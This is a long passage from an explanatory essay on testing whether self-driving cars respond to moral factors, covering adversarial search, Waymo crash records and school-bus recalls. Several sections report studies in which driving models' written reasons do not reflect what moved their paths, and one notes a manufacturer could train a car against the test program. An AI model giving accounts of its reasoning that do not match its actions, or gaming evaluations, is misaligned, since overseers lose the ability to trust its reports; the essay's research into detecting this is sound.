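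| 1 | 2 | Day | 38 | 31 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | Dusk | 37 | 31 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | Day | 36 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | Dusk | 35 | 33 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | Day | 34 | 33 | 4 |

In the first round, parked cars raise the score more than dusk does, so the program adds more of them and finds a failure in the second round. The car slows for a row of parked cars but hardly distinguishes a child from an adult, although a child between parked cars is harder to see and needs more care. A fixed test on the open street would have passed this car with 5 km/h to spare. A search for crashes would also have missed this failure, because nobody steps into the road.

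A second search can use *F*₂. Suppose the car passes the child beside six parked cars at 33 km/h when she wears a grey coat and at 30 km/h when she wears a red one. With ε set to 1 km/h, the score is 3 − 1 = 2, which is another failure.

Some of the highest scores will be high by chance, so the tester should rerun each reported pair several times and count only the failures that recur.

### A search over pairs in CARLA

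*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) presents a program with this kind of objective. It keeps one collection of scenes and another of changes, such as adding a pedestrian at the roadside. It pairs scenes with changes, scores each pair by how badly the car breaks the expected relation, and breeds new scenes and changes from the best. One relation requires the car to slow by at least 20 per cent when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. The program scores only the part of the drive when the pedestrian is close enough to matter. It also aligns the speed records from the two runs, so that stopping a second later in one doesn't count as a difference in behaviour.

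The team tested InterFuser, then one of the best driving systems on CARLA's public leaderboard. With about 200 simulations per search, the program found an average of 3.8 distinct, fairly severe violations of the relations that require slowing, compared with 2.1 for random sampling and 1.8 for a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves each scene and its change as a single unit. Random sampling was sometimes better at finding mild violations that were very different from one another, so including some random scenes would help a tester who wants breadth.

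Three safety experts then watched videos of the 50 worst cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that a case involved a safety risk was between 4.1 and 4.5. They saw only severe cases, with the violation highlighted, which may have raised their ratings.

The program would need two adjustments to test moral factors. It can apply several changes at once, such as nightfall and an extra pedestrian, so the tester would have to limit it to one change to identify the factor responsible. The tester would also have to add moral relations, because the existing ones concern the presence of road users, the weather and the geometry of the scene, and none compares a child with an adult. Tang and colleagues did search with moral relations, but mainly for collisions that the car could no longer avoid.

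A search can vary only what is on the tester's list, though a language model might suggest additions. In *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes scenarios, receives the test results and proposes harder ones. The model tends to produce round numbers such as 50 where 51.7 might expose the fault, so the method uses random changes to make finer adjustments.

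### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, have also called for adversarial tests, in a 2026 *Nature* roadmap for testing the moral competence of language models. They distinguish moral *performance*, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations, according to the UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of one co-author's university. A language model may perform well by imitation, because it has seen the standard test questions and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, and recommend questions that the model can't have seen before.

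A driving policy that uses no language can have the same problem, because a network that imitates human drivers can learn a shortcut. Adversarial search helps here too, since it generates scenes that nobody put in the training data. Like any driving test, though, it gives evidence about whether the car tracks a factor, not whether the car reasons about it.

Some of the roadmap's concerns about language models must be adapted for driving policies. Language models sometimes give opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it is multiple-choice or open-ended. A driving policy receives no questions, so the tester varies details of the scene, such as coats and shadows, instead of wording. Language models may also guess what the questioner wants to hear, which has no obvious counterpart in a policy that receives only images and a route.

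Haas and colleagues' point about interacting considerations applies almost unchanged to self-driving cars. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Similarly, how much a car should slow for a child depends on the light and the parked cars around her. An adversarial search can concentrate on the combinations of such factors where the car's response weakens.

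Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object in *Discerning What Matters* that moral tests for language models rely too heavily on ready-made scenarios with the moral features already highlighted. A planner given an object list with the label "child" gets the same help, so the tester should also run the search with the car's normal sensors.

Haas and colleagues don't expect a clever test to settle moral disagreements between cultures, and suggest that developing tests for each culture may take an international effort. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that reasonable disagreement rules out a definitive answer key, and that tests should assess whether responses are reasonable and consistent. Searching for pairs requires less agreement than writing an answer key, because *F*₁ requires only the direction and minimum size of the change. For disputed factors, such as a pedestrian's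 fault, the tester can search for the largest difference in behaviour and publish it.

The roadmap also calls for confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. A search that finds no failures can't supply this evidence. In the InterFuser experiment, neither the program nor the two methods it was compared with found a case where fog or rain changed the steering by more than the tolerance. Yousefizadeh and colleagues suggest that InterFuser handles weather well, but a longer search might have found such a case. For a confirmatory test, the tester fixes a set of pairs in advance and counts how often the car responds as it should.

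### Contrived and unavoidable failures

Manufacturers can object that a powerful enough adversary will defeat any car. The results from Guo and colleagues at the highest levels support this objection. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) also support it in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, where they report that adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that no car could have avoided and to keep finding the same types. To address this, they changed the reward so that it also depends on how far the car departs from a formal model of safe driving. The search then found a wider range of failures.

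Pal and colleagues restrict the adversary to the road and take its movements from a model of real traffic. They also measure how closely its speed, acceleration and jerk match those of ordinary driving, though a smooth manoeuvre can still be one that hardly any driver would attempt. When searching for a near-collision, they direct the adversary at where the planner's car will be shortly instead of where it is now, which gives the planner more time to react.

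A solvability check with a reference planner can remove the remaining impossible scenes. For pairs like those in the worked example, a calculation is enough. Slowing from 40 to 30 km/h with gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared takes about 14 metres, plus about 6 metres for a half-second reaction. If the child was visible at least 20 metres before the point where the tester measures the speed, the car had room to slow down.

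Realism limits can also hide the most important failures. Koren and colleagues used a pedestrian model in which people are most likely to hold their course at a steady speed, so a collision with a child who suddenly starts running would score worse than one with an adult who keeps walking. Penalising any departure from recorded traffic similarly worsens the scores of collisions with wheelchair users if few appear in the recordings. The tester should judge a child's movements against those of other children, and shouldn't penalise a scene just because the person in it belongs to a small group.

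### Failures and their frequency

An adversarial search looks for scenarios that cause failures, so its failure rate doesn't measure how often accidents would happen in normal driving. In the nuPlan experiment, 26 per cent of runs had at-fault collisions, but this doesn't mean that the planner would crash in a quarter of its encounters on the road. Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by likelihood, but that likelihood depends on the tester's model of how people move, and in the crosswalk version *M* is only a proxy for probability.

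This doesn't matter for a claim that a car *always* gives children more room, because one repeatable counterexample refutes it. But a regulator deciding whether to approve the car also needs to know how common the circumstances are. In the parked-car example, the search has narrowed that question to how often children stand beside four or more parked cars, which recordings of real streets can answer. This might happen every afternoon on a residential street near a school.

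### Retraining on each failure

If the manufacturer retrains the car on every failure the search finds, those scenarios are no longer held out. *RiskStage* (2026) illustrates the risk with an experiment that fine-tuned three end-to-end driving models on different mixtures of original and adversarial scenarios. The models had the fewest collisions on 119 separate adversarial scenarios when they were trained only on adversarial ones. But in closed-loop driving, tested on only ten scenarios, they scored best when the adversarial share was 25 or 50 per cent. A developer who judged progress by the adversarial collisions alone would have raised that share past the level that gave the best closed-loop driving.

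Testers can repeat a search after every update to find weaknesses in the new version that a fixed set of scenarios might miss. In the worked example, a manufacturer might retrain the car to slow for children beside four or six parked cars, and a new search might show that it still doesn't slow for them beside a row of bins. Each search in the InterFuser experiment took about two and a half hours on one server, so repeating it for every release is practical.

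An update can also damage behaviour that was sound. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) adapted their program to run each pair on two versions of the software and look for pairs where one version breaks a relation much more badly than the other. The program starts from scenes based on real driving data and penalises large departures from them. It then derives simple rules describing when the versions differ. For a moral factor, such a rule might be "at dusk, with more than three parked cars". An examiner could use it to check whether an update had made the car less careful around children, even if the car's overall score had improved.

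A manufacturer with its own copy of the search program could train the car against it until the program found no failures. The independent keeper of the sealed scenarios should therefore also keep the starting scenes and part of the list of changes secret, and sometimes switch to a different search method. The search should be allowed the same number of simulations for every version of the car, since a shorter search would find fewer failures even in an unchanged car.

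## Do a policy's stated reasons or inner workings show what moved it?

Even if a car slowed for a child in every scene a search could find, its driving wouldn't show whether it reasoned about her. Vision-language-action models seem to offer this evidence, because they write about the scene as well as planning a path. Such a model might write "Slow down for the child at the kerb" and then plan a slower path. If that sentence explained the slowing, an examiner could check the car's reasons by reading them.

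But the sentence might have no effect on the car. The model produces both its text and its path from the same inputs: camera images, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. Training typically rewards text that resembles reference text and a path that resembles a human driver's, and a model can do well on both without basing its path on the text. It could learn to mention the child because she is in the images, and to slow down because the car was already slowing.

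In some designs, the model's written reasoning cannot influence the car's path. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, point out that OneVL computes its path from internal values that exist before it writes any text. AutoVLA writes its text first and continues straight into the path, so the text can affect the path but need not. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey from NVIDIA, which makes the Alpamayo driving models, warns that text may look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

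The explanations used to train a driving model may themselves have been written after the fact. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 driving samples, by showing the language model GPT-4.1 each scene with the path the human driver went on to take and having it explain that path. Nobody had recorded the driver's actual reasons, so a model trained on these explanations learns to produce plausible reasons.

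### Rewriting the text

A tester can check whether a model's written reasoning affects its driving by changing the text and having the model plan again from the same images. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). Among other edits, they deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, or rewrote the decision to call for a different manoeuvre. For example, they changed a text about nudging left past a truck on the right to one about nudging right past a truck on the left.

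Any rewording can shift a path slightly, so the team also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning. They then calculated

Δ = *d*(edit) − *d*(paraphrase),

where *d* is the average distance between the path planned from the changed text and the one planned from the original. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives Δ for the two text edits and the plain distance for the cameras, all in metres. ORION's figures come from different recordings.

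| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |

Changing the decision stated in ORION's text moved its path no more than paraphrasing it did. AutoVLA reacted more to missing text than to wrong text. The text's meaning had the most effect in Alpamayo-1.5, where rewriting the decision moved the path about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. Manalu and colleagues describe the link between text and action as weak overall. That understates the effect in Alpamayo-1.5, because the end of its path moved by 2.1 metres on average, which could matter a great deal next to a cyclist.

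The experiment shows that an examiner would learn little from ORION's or AutoVLA's text about what influenced their driving. It doesn't rank the models by safety, because a model is sometimes right to ignore its text. If the text wrongly describes the road as clear while the cameras show a pedestrian, the model should stop.

The team also compared unedited text with the path that came with it. When AutoVLA's text called for a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one set of recordings and 66 of 74 from another. On the second set, Alpamayo-1.5 followed its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The measure may be unfair to Alpamayo-1.5, since some of its texts describe a small nudge within the lane, and a bend in the road can shift the end of the path further sideways than the nudge does.

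AutoVLA's text and path nearly always agreed on direction, yet rewriting the decision in the text moved the path only a tenth as far as blanking the cameras did. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the text influenced the path. The two may agree because both follow the route instruction the model receives, such as "turn left".

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased from the images the object that the model's text had given as a reason, along with its shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. In 425 cases across three models, the new text never implied that the missing object was still there. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, the text from Alpamayo-1.5 changed from nudging right past a stopped truck to nudging left, while the path stayed almost the same. A model's text can therefore reflect what it detected without reliably showing what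 the car will do.

### When the text and the path disagree

When a model's text and its planned path disagree, either could be at fault. Wagner and colleagues tested ten models on KITScenes LongTail, a collection of unusual situations that includes roadworks, accidents and bad weather. For each scenario, they compared four steering and acceleration actions described in the text with those in the planned path. All four matched in 3 to 50 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. AutoVLA's rate was 29 per cent, far below its agreement in the KAIST study, where only left or right had to match.

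The team then used a simple model of how a car moves to convert the stated actions into a path, and scored both paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for expert driving. The table shows six of the ten models. Its "text wins" column gives how often the stated actions scored higher when text and path disagreed, excluding ties.

| Model | All actions match | Text wins | Score of planned path | Score of stated actions |
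|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 86% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39% | 80% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 76% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 61% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 46% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 38% | 5.06 | 4.69 |

In eight of the ten models, the stated actions scored higher on average than the planned paths. Wagner and colleagues conclude that most of these models reason adequately but fail to turn their reasoning into a path. In the two Alpamayo models, the planned paths scored higher.

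The conversion puts the text at a disadvantage, because a word like "decelerate" doesn't specify how hard to brake. Even the human expert's actions scored only 5.93 after the same conversion. This makes the text's higher scores in eight models more impressive, and its lower scores in the Alpamayo models less significant. But some of the eight were easy to beat. Three are general-purpose models with no specific driving training, and two small models often just repeated the car's past path as its future one.

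Wagner and colleagues suggest building cars that carry out their stated actions, so that the text controls the car by design. This would not show why the model chose those actions. If the text reads "slow down because a child is at the kerb", the car would slow down, but the model could have based that decision on the car's falling speed and added the child as a plausible reason.

### Driving without the text

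If a model's written reasoning guided its path, removing that reasoning should make the driving worse. When Wagner and colleagues hid or cut off the reasoning in four models, three scored slightly higher and one slightly lower. They also raised the randomness of the two Alpamayo models' text until it became nonsense, and the scores of the planned paths fell only moderately.

Song and colleagues trained versions of one model with different inputs and tested them on the nuPlan benchmark. The version with images, reasoning, and a written record of the car's motion and route scored 92.4 out of 100 in closed-loop tests. Without reasoning it scored 92.6, and without reasoning or images it scored 92.5. The version with images and reasoning but no written record scored 79.2.

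On this evidence, Song and colleagues propose that such models' reasoning is a by-product of training. But a planner scores 92.5 on the test without seeing the road, so the test can't show whether reasoning would help when a child runs out in front of the car. The other traffic in these tests also didn't react to the car.

Another of their experiments is more convincing because it produced a contradiction within a single scene. Without changing the images, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded history, so that a recent drift to the left became one to the right. The planned path reversed direction. In every sample they inspected from one of their models, the text still gave correct reasons for the original manoeuvre, even though the path went the other way.

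*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths (*r* = −0.1). But with only 13 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate correlation remains possible.

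The benchmark's labels also describe what affected the recorded car, which may differ from what should have affected it. A road user is "active" if removing her would have changed the car's motion, and "dormant" if she had no effect yet but soon could. If a human driver passed a child at the kerb without slowing, the child would be labelled dormant, and a model could answer correctly by treating her as no reason to slow down.

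The studies don't fully agree about Alpamayo-1.5. Chembu and colleagues replaced its reasoning with contradictory versions in one scene, and its path never changed. The KAIST edits did move its path noticeably on average, and that result deserves more weight because it covers hundreds of scenes. It is also compatible with the small effect of nonsense text on driving scores, since a path can shift by half a metre without scoring any worse, and a clear false instruction may mislead a model more than nonsense does.

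### Moral reasoning on paper

Researchers have run many more moral tests on language models than on driving models, and a manufacturer whose car uses a language model might cite its score. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Nearly all gave the model a scenario in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant features. Snoswell and colleagues judged that just one paper required the model to extract those features from a raw stream of information. Only five used anything other than text, and none investigated whether a model's justification was the real basis of its verdict.

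Kilov and colleagues measured how much this preparation helps. They gave six language models 12 scenarios from published tests, and nearly 600 people compared the models' answers with each other and with answers from members of the public. Four models were better than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, and none were worse. The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios, burying the features among irrelevant details and removing the morally loaded words. On these, three models did worse than the public and none did better. The lowest-rated, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an estimated chance of about 41 per cent of winning a direct comparison with a member of the public.

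The team compared the models with the best public answer it had picked for each scenario, not a typical one. But it did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain the reversal. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The finding that carries over to driving is that highlighting the relevant features can raise a model's score, because nobody highlights a child for a car on the street.

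*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria, such as points that good reasoning should mention, and a language model judged which ones each tested model had met. There were 23,018 criteria across 1,000 scenarios. The 14 tested models met an average of 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those on weighing considerations against one another. (The paper's table and text disagree on the second figure, which the text gives as 41.5 per cent.) Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote more and so met more criteria. The scores show which considerations a model mentions, but not whether it used them.

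*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 language models on crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine survey, most of them on at least 10,000 each. In the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, obeying the law raised a group's chance of being spared by about 70 percentage points, but in later versions it made almost no difference. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured the car's passengers, and a later one favoured pedestrians just as strongly. These models are now old, but a manufacturer that updates its language model could see similar shifts, so a moral test result applies only to the version tested.

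Even a perfect score on all these tests wouldn't be enough to certify a car. In the tests, a model reads a description of the child and answers with a verdict or a paragraph, but a car has to find her in its camera images and choose a speed early enough to keep her safe. In the driving models studied so far, the path also often depends little on what the model writes.

The text can still help a tester look for faults. If it describes the pavement as empty when a child is standing on it, the perception system is the first thing to check. A mismatch between the stated action and the path is also worth investigating, whichever is better.

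### Planners with readable rules

Engineers can also write moral factors into a planner explicitly. The ethical trajectory planner that Geisslinger and colleagues published in 2022 compares candidate paths by the risk they impose on everyone on the road. A simplified cost of this type, for a path *T*, is

*C*(*T*) = Σ *P*ᵢ*H*ᵢ + λ × delay,

where *P*ᵢ*H*ᵢ is the risk to person *i* (the probability of a collision times the harm), and λ sets how much risk the planner will accept to save a second. The planner picks the path with the lowest cost.

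An inspector can see from this line that everyone's risk counts equally and that skin tone doesn't appear. The value of λ sets how the manufacturer trades passengers' time against other people's safety. That trade-off is one of the disputed factors on the provisional list, and a regulator could read the manufacturer's position on it directly from λ.

Such a planner also comes closer than a driving score to supporting the claim that a car reasons. It assigns numbers to the chance of hitting the child and to how badly she would be hurt, and weighs both against the delay. An inspector can confirm that these numbers determine the path, though whether weighing them counts as reasoning is a philosophical question.

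Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose a readable layer that sits on top of any planner and scores the paths it suggests. They tried it on the case of the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines, who here rides at 5 km/h. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants room and doesn't want a car behind her for long. Each path *T* receives the score

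*S*(*T*) = *Q*(*w*) × [*w*₁*F*₁(*T*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*T*) + *w*₃*F*₃(*T*)],

where each *F* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the path suits one of the three people, averaged over the whole drive. The weights *w* set how much each person counts. *Q* is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when any of them is zero, so that nobody can be left out.

With equal weights, the path that overtook the cyclist most closely scored highest, and waiting behind her scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues take this to mean that, in this setting, a close overtake satisfies the three people's reasons better than waiting. A tester who expects more care around vulnerable people would see it as a sign that the scoring is wrong.

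This can happen because the cyclist's score falls slowly as the car gets closer to her. When the car's distance *d* from her is below a threshold *d*₀, the part of her score that measures room is e^(−0.2(*d*₀ − *d*)), with distances in metres. If the threshold is 1.5 metres, passing at half a metre scores 0.82, and hitting her scores 0.74. The driver's score falls much faster, reaching 0.14 when he has waited ten seconds past the limit of his patience. Averaging over the whole drive further reduces the effect of a close pass that lasts only a second or two.

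Inspection turns up two smaller problems. *Q* depends on the weights and not on the path, so for any fixed set of positive weights it multiplies every path's score by the same amount and can't change which path is chosen. The paper also gives *Q* as 0.487 for weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, while its published formula gives 0.404. Readers can find such an error in a readable rule by redoing the arithmetic, but a comparable flaw in a trained network could go unnoticed for years.

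Inspecting the rule can't establish whether it receives the right numbers. If the cameras miss the child, her estimated collision probability is zero and her safety adds nothing to the cost, however much weight the formula gives it. A prediction stage that underestimates how often children run into the road would have a similar effect. A scoring layer can also choose only among the paths the planner proposes, so it can't make the car slow down early if none of those paths does. Rules may also fail to apply when they should, as with Pu and colleagues' rule for braking gently near children.

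A car with a readable planner therefore needs the same paired tests as any other car, run both with its normal sensors and with an exact list of road users. Inspecting the planner makes those tests more efficient, because the tester can see which factors it is supposed to respond to and where its response is likely to be weak.

### Looking inside a learned planner

A trained network has no such formula to read, but researchers can examine the values it computes while planning a path. One approach uses *attention*, the weights many networks use to combine earlier pieces of their input when producing the next piece of output. Song and colleagues measured the distribution of attention in the final layer of one of their models.

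| Source | While writing its reasoning | While planning the path |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 11.5% | 1.8% |
| Record of motion and route | 10.4% | 27.0% |
| Its own written reasoning | – | 19.4% |

Most of the remaining attention went to other text. The low figure for images during planning fits the finding that the model planned just as well without them. Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected, but a fifth of the attention is a large share for reasoning that has almost no effect on the plan. Attention is also an unreliable measure of influence, since a network can attend to something that makes no difference to its output. Their experiment of replacing the stated decision is better evidence, as it lowered the closed-loop score by only 0.2 points, although the path can change without changing the score.

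A more specific approach is to train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from the network's internal values whether the person at the kerb is a child or an adult. If the probe succeeds on new scenes, the network holds that information. But the planner may not use it, just as a model can write "child" and still plan the same path it would for an adult.

A researcher can test whether the planner uses the information by changing the internal values without changing the images. If the values for an adult at the kerb differ consistently from those for a child, the researcher can shift them from the adult pattern to the child pattern and check whether the planned speed falls by at least δ, the smallest change worth counting. The researcher also applies random shifts of equal size in the same scene, because any disturbance might slow the car. If only the shift towards the child pattern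 lowers the speed, that pattern influences how the car drives.

The pattern might still represent something other than childhood. Most children in the training scenes are short, so the probe may have learned to detect height. If the probe classifies the short adult from the paired tests as a child, and shifting the values towards the child pattern slows the car, the researcher has probably found the part of the network that responds to short pedestrians.

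## What does driving on public roads add?

On public roads, a self-driving car meets people whom no tester placed there, sometimes in combinations that no scenario library contains. Each journey is therefore a kind of held-out test, although a robotaxi company drives the same streets every day and can train its next release on the recordings. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's robotaxis use only urban roads that the company has already mapped, so good results there don't rule out that the system has memorised those places.

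On public roads, several factors also usually change together. Children tend to stand at kerbs near schools, at certain hours, where traffic is slow and parents have parked along the road. If a fleet passes children more slowly than adults, any of these conditions could be the reason. A company could come closer to a paired test by comparing its cars' speeds past children and adults at the same kerb and hour. But the data Waymo offers for download covers crashes and mileage, not the speeds at which its cars pass people.

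### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's own analysis compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
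|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and traffic volumes in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo's analysts increase these figures to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. They can't adjust for the time of day, because the traffic data contains only annual averages. They don't report deaths separately, because the fleet hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

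The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers' for all such crashes and 81 per cent lower for those with injuries. The second figure is very close to Waymo's own. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. The institute criticised the federal reporting system because it doesn't require companies to disclose their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash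 rates.

Another criticism, which Bryan Reimer of MIT makes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles come from versions that no longer exist. Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics. That is true, but combining the versions could hide a fault in one release.

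The pedestrian figure is good evidence that the cars respond to people on foot. Chance alone is not a plausible explanation, since a count of 7 is compatible with a long-run average of at most about 14, far below 93. The figure is much weaker evidence that the cars respond to a pedestrian's vulnerability, because the table doesn't separate children from adults, and a fleet that drove cautiously around everyone would also hit few children.

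### Low crash rates without tracking

Suppose two fleets are identical except that one slows for children at the kerb and the other passes them as fast as it passes adults. This difference leads to an injury only if a child steps out at a distance where the slower car could stop but the faster one couldn't. In the example of cars travelling at 30 and 50 km/h, that distance was about 9 to 21 metres ahead of the car.

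Suppose each fleet passes a child at the kerb *N* times, and *q* is the chance that a pass ends in an injury that slowing would have prevented. The second fleet then has *Nq* more injuries on average. If each fleet drives 271 million miles and passes a child every ten miles, *N* is about 27 million. If *q* is one in 10 million, the second fleet injures about three more children.

The first fleet has 180 injury crashes and the second has 183, so both have 82 per cent fewer than the human benchmark. The second fleet has 10 pedestrian crashes to the first fleet's 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The values of *N* and *q* are invented, but the argument works for any factor that seldom decides whether there is a crash. A paired test avoids this problem because the missing response is visible in the car's speed every time it passes a child.

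A collision with a child also doesn't show, on its own, whether the car responded to a morally relevant factor. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a pupil near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA, the US road safety agency, opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The girl had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between two vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) when it braked, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. That speed could have been a response to the school, to the queue, or to neither. To find out, an investigator would need to know how fast the same software drives past a similar queue with no school nearby.

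### The school buses

Traffic violations can show more than crashes do about whether a car responds to a factor, if the law makes clear when the factor is present. A stopped American school bus uses flashing red lights and an arm that swings out from its side to signal that children may be crossing.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way, and it deployed the software widely in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued along the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report.

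Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA on 10 December. Its software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which Waymo updated between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. It reported no collisions, so none of these violations would have appeared in the crash comparison.

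The cars slowed or stopped before driving on, so a failure to detect the bus is an unlikely explanation. Memorising is also a poor explanation, because the behaviour appeared when the prediction method changed. On Waymo's account, the software mispredicted the situation and then prioritised clearing the path over waiting. The report doesn't establish which cue made the cars stop, so they may have relied on a shortcut, such as the colour of the bus. The report also describes the system as having "reasoned that it should proceed", but that refers to a calculation about obstruction and isn't evidence that the system considered the children.

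A test that ended once the car stopped would have missed this fault. A tester could look for it with two scenes in which the bus has its arm out and the car is waiting. The car blocks the bus's path in only one of them, but it should stay put in both until the arm folds back.

### Violations after the update

Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update, but the earliest reports are ambiguous. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. According to The Robot Report, five of them happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software. The update didn't reach every car until 17 November, so some of those five may have involved the old version.

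That can't explain the later cases. Education Week (2026) reports that on 19 December, a bus camera in Austin recorded a Waymo moving through the opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to the bus. More incidents followed in January and March. When NHTSA opened its recall query in November 2026, it said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

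The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the query came almost a year after the update. If there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten, 60 per cent would have come after the update, even though the monthly number would have dropped from 10 to 3. The real total isn't public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March.

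Even with the total, an examiner would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered. The examiner would need the same count to check Waymo's belief, reported in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Human drivers break the school bus laws an estimated 42 million times a year, but they encounter many more stopped buses than Waymo's cars do.

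One of the January cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up pupils in Austin. It sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report.

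The car's question suggests that its software had not confidently interpreted the lights and arms, which would be a perception fault. The car waited for an answer before moving, so the incident is weak evidence about how the decision policy treats a bus whose signals the software has recognised. A car can therefore commit the same violation after an update from a different fault. Phil Koopman, who writes on the safety of self-driving cars, argues that the recall failed to fully address the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). That is a fair conclusion about the violations, but it leaves open whether the recall fixed the original fault.

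### The construction closures

Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. It stopped freeway rides nationwide after incidents in May 2026, made changes, and began gradually resuming the rides in late July. A 2026 recall notice from NHTSA describes software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone "and continue driving at speed".

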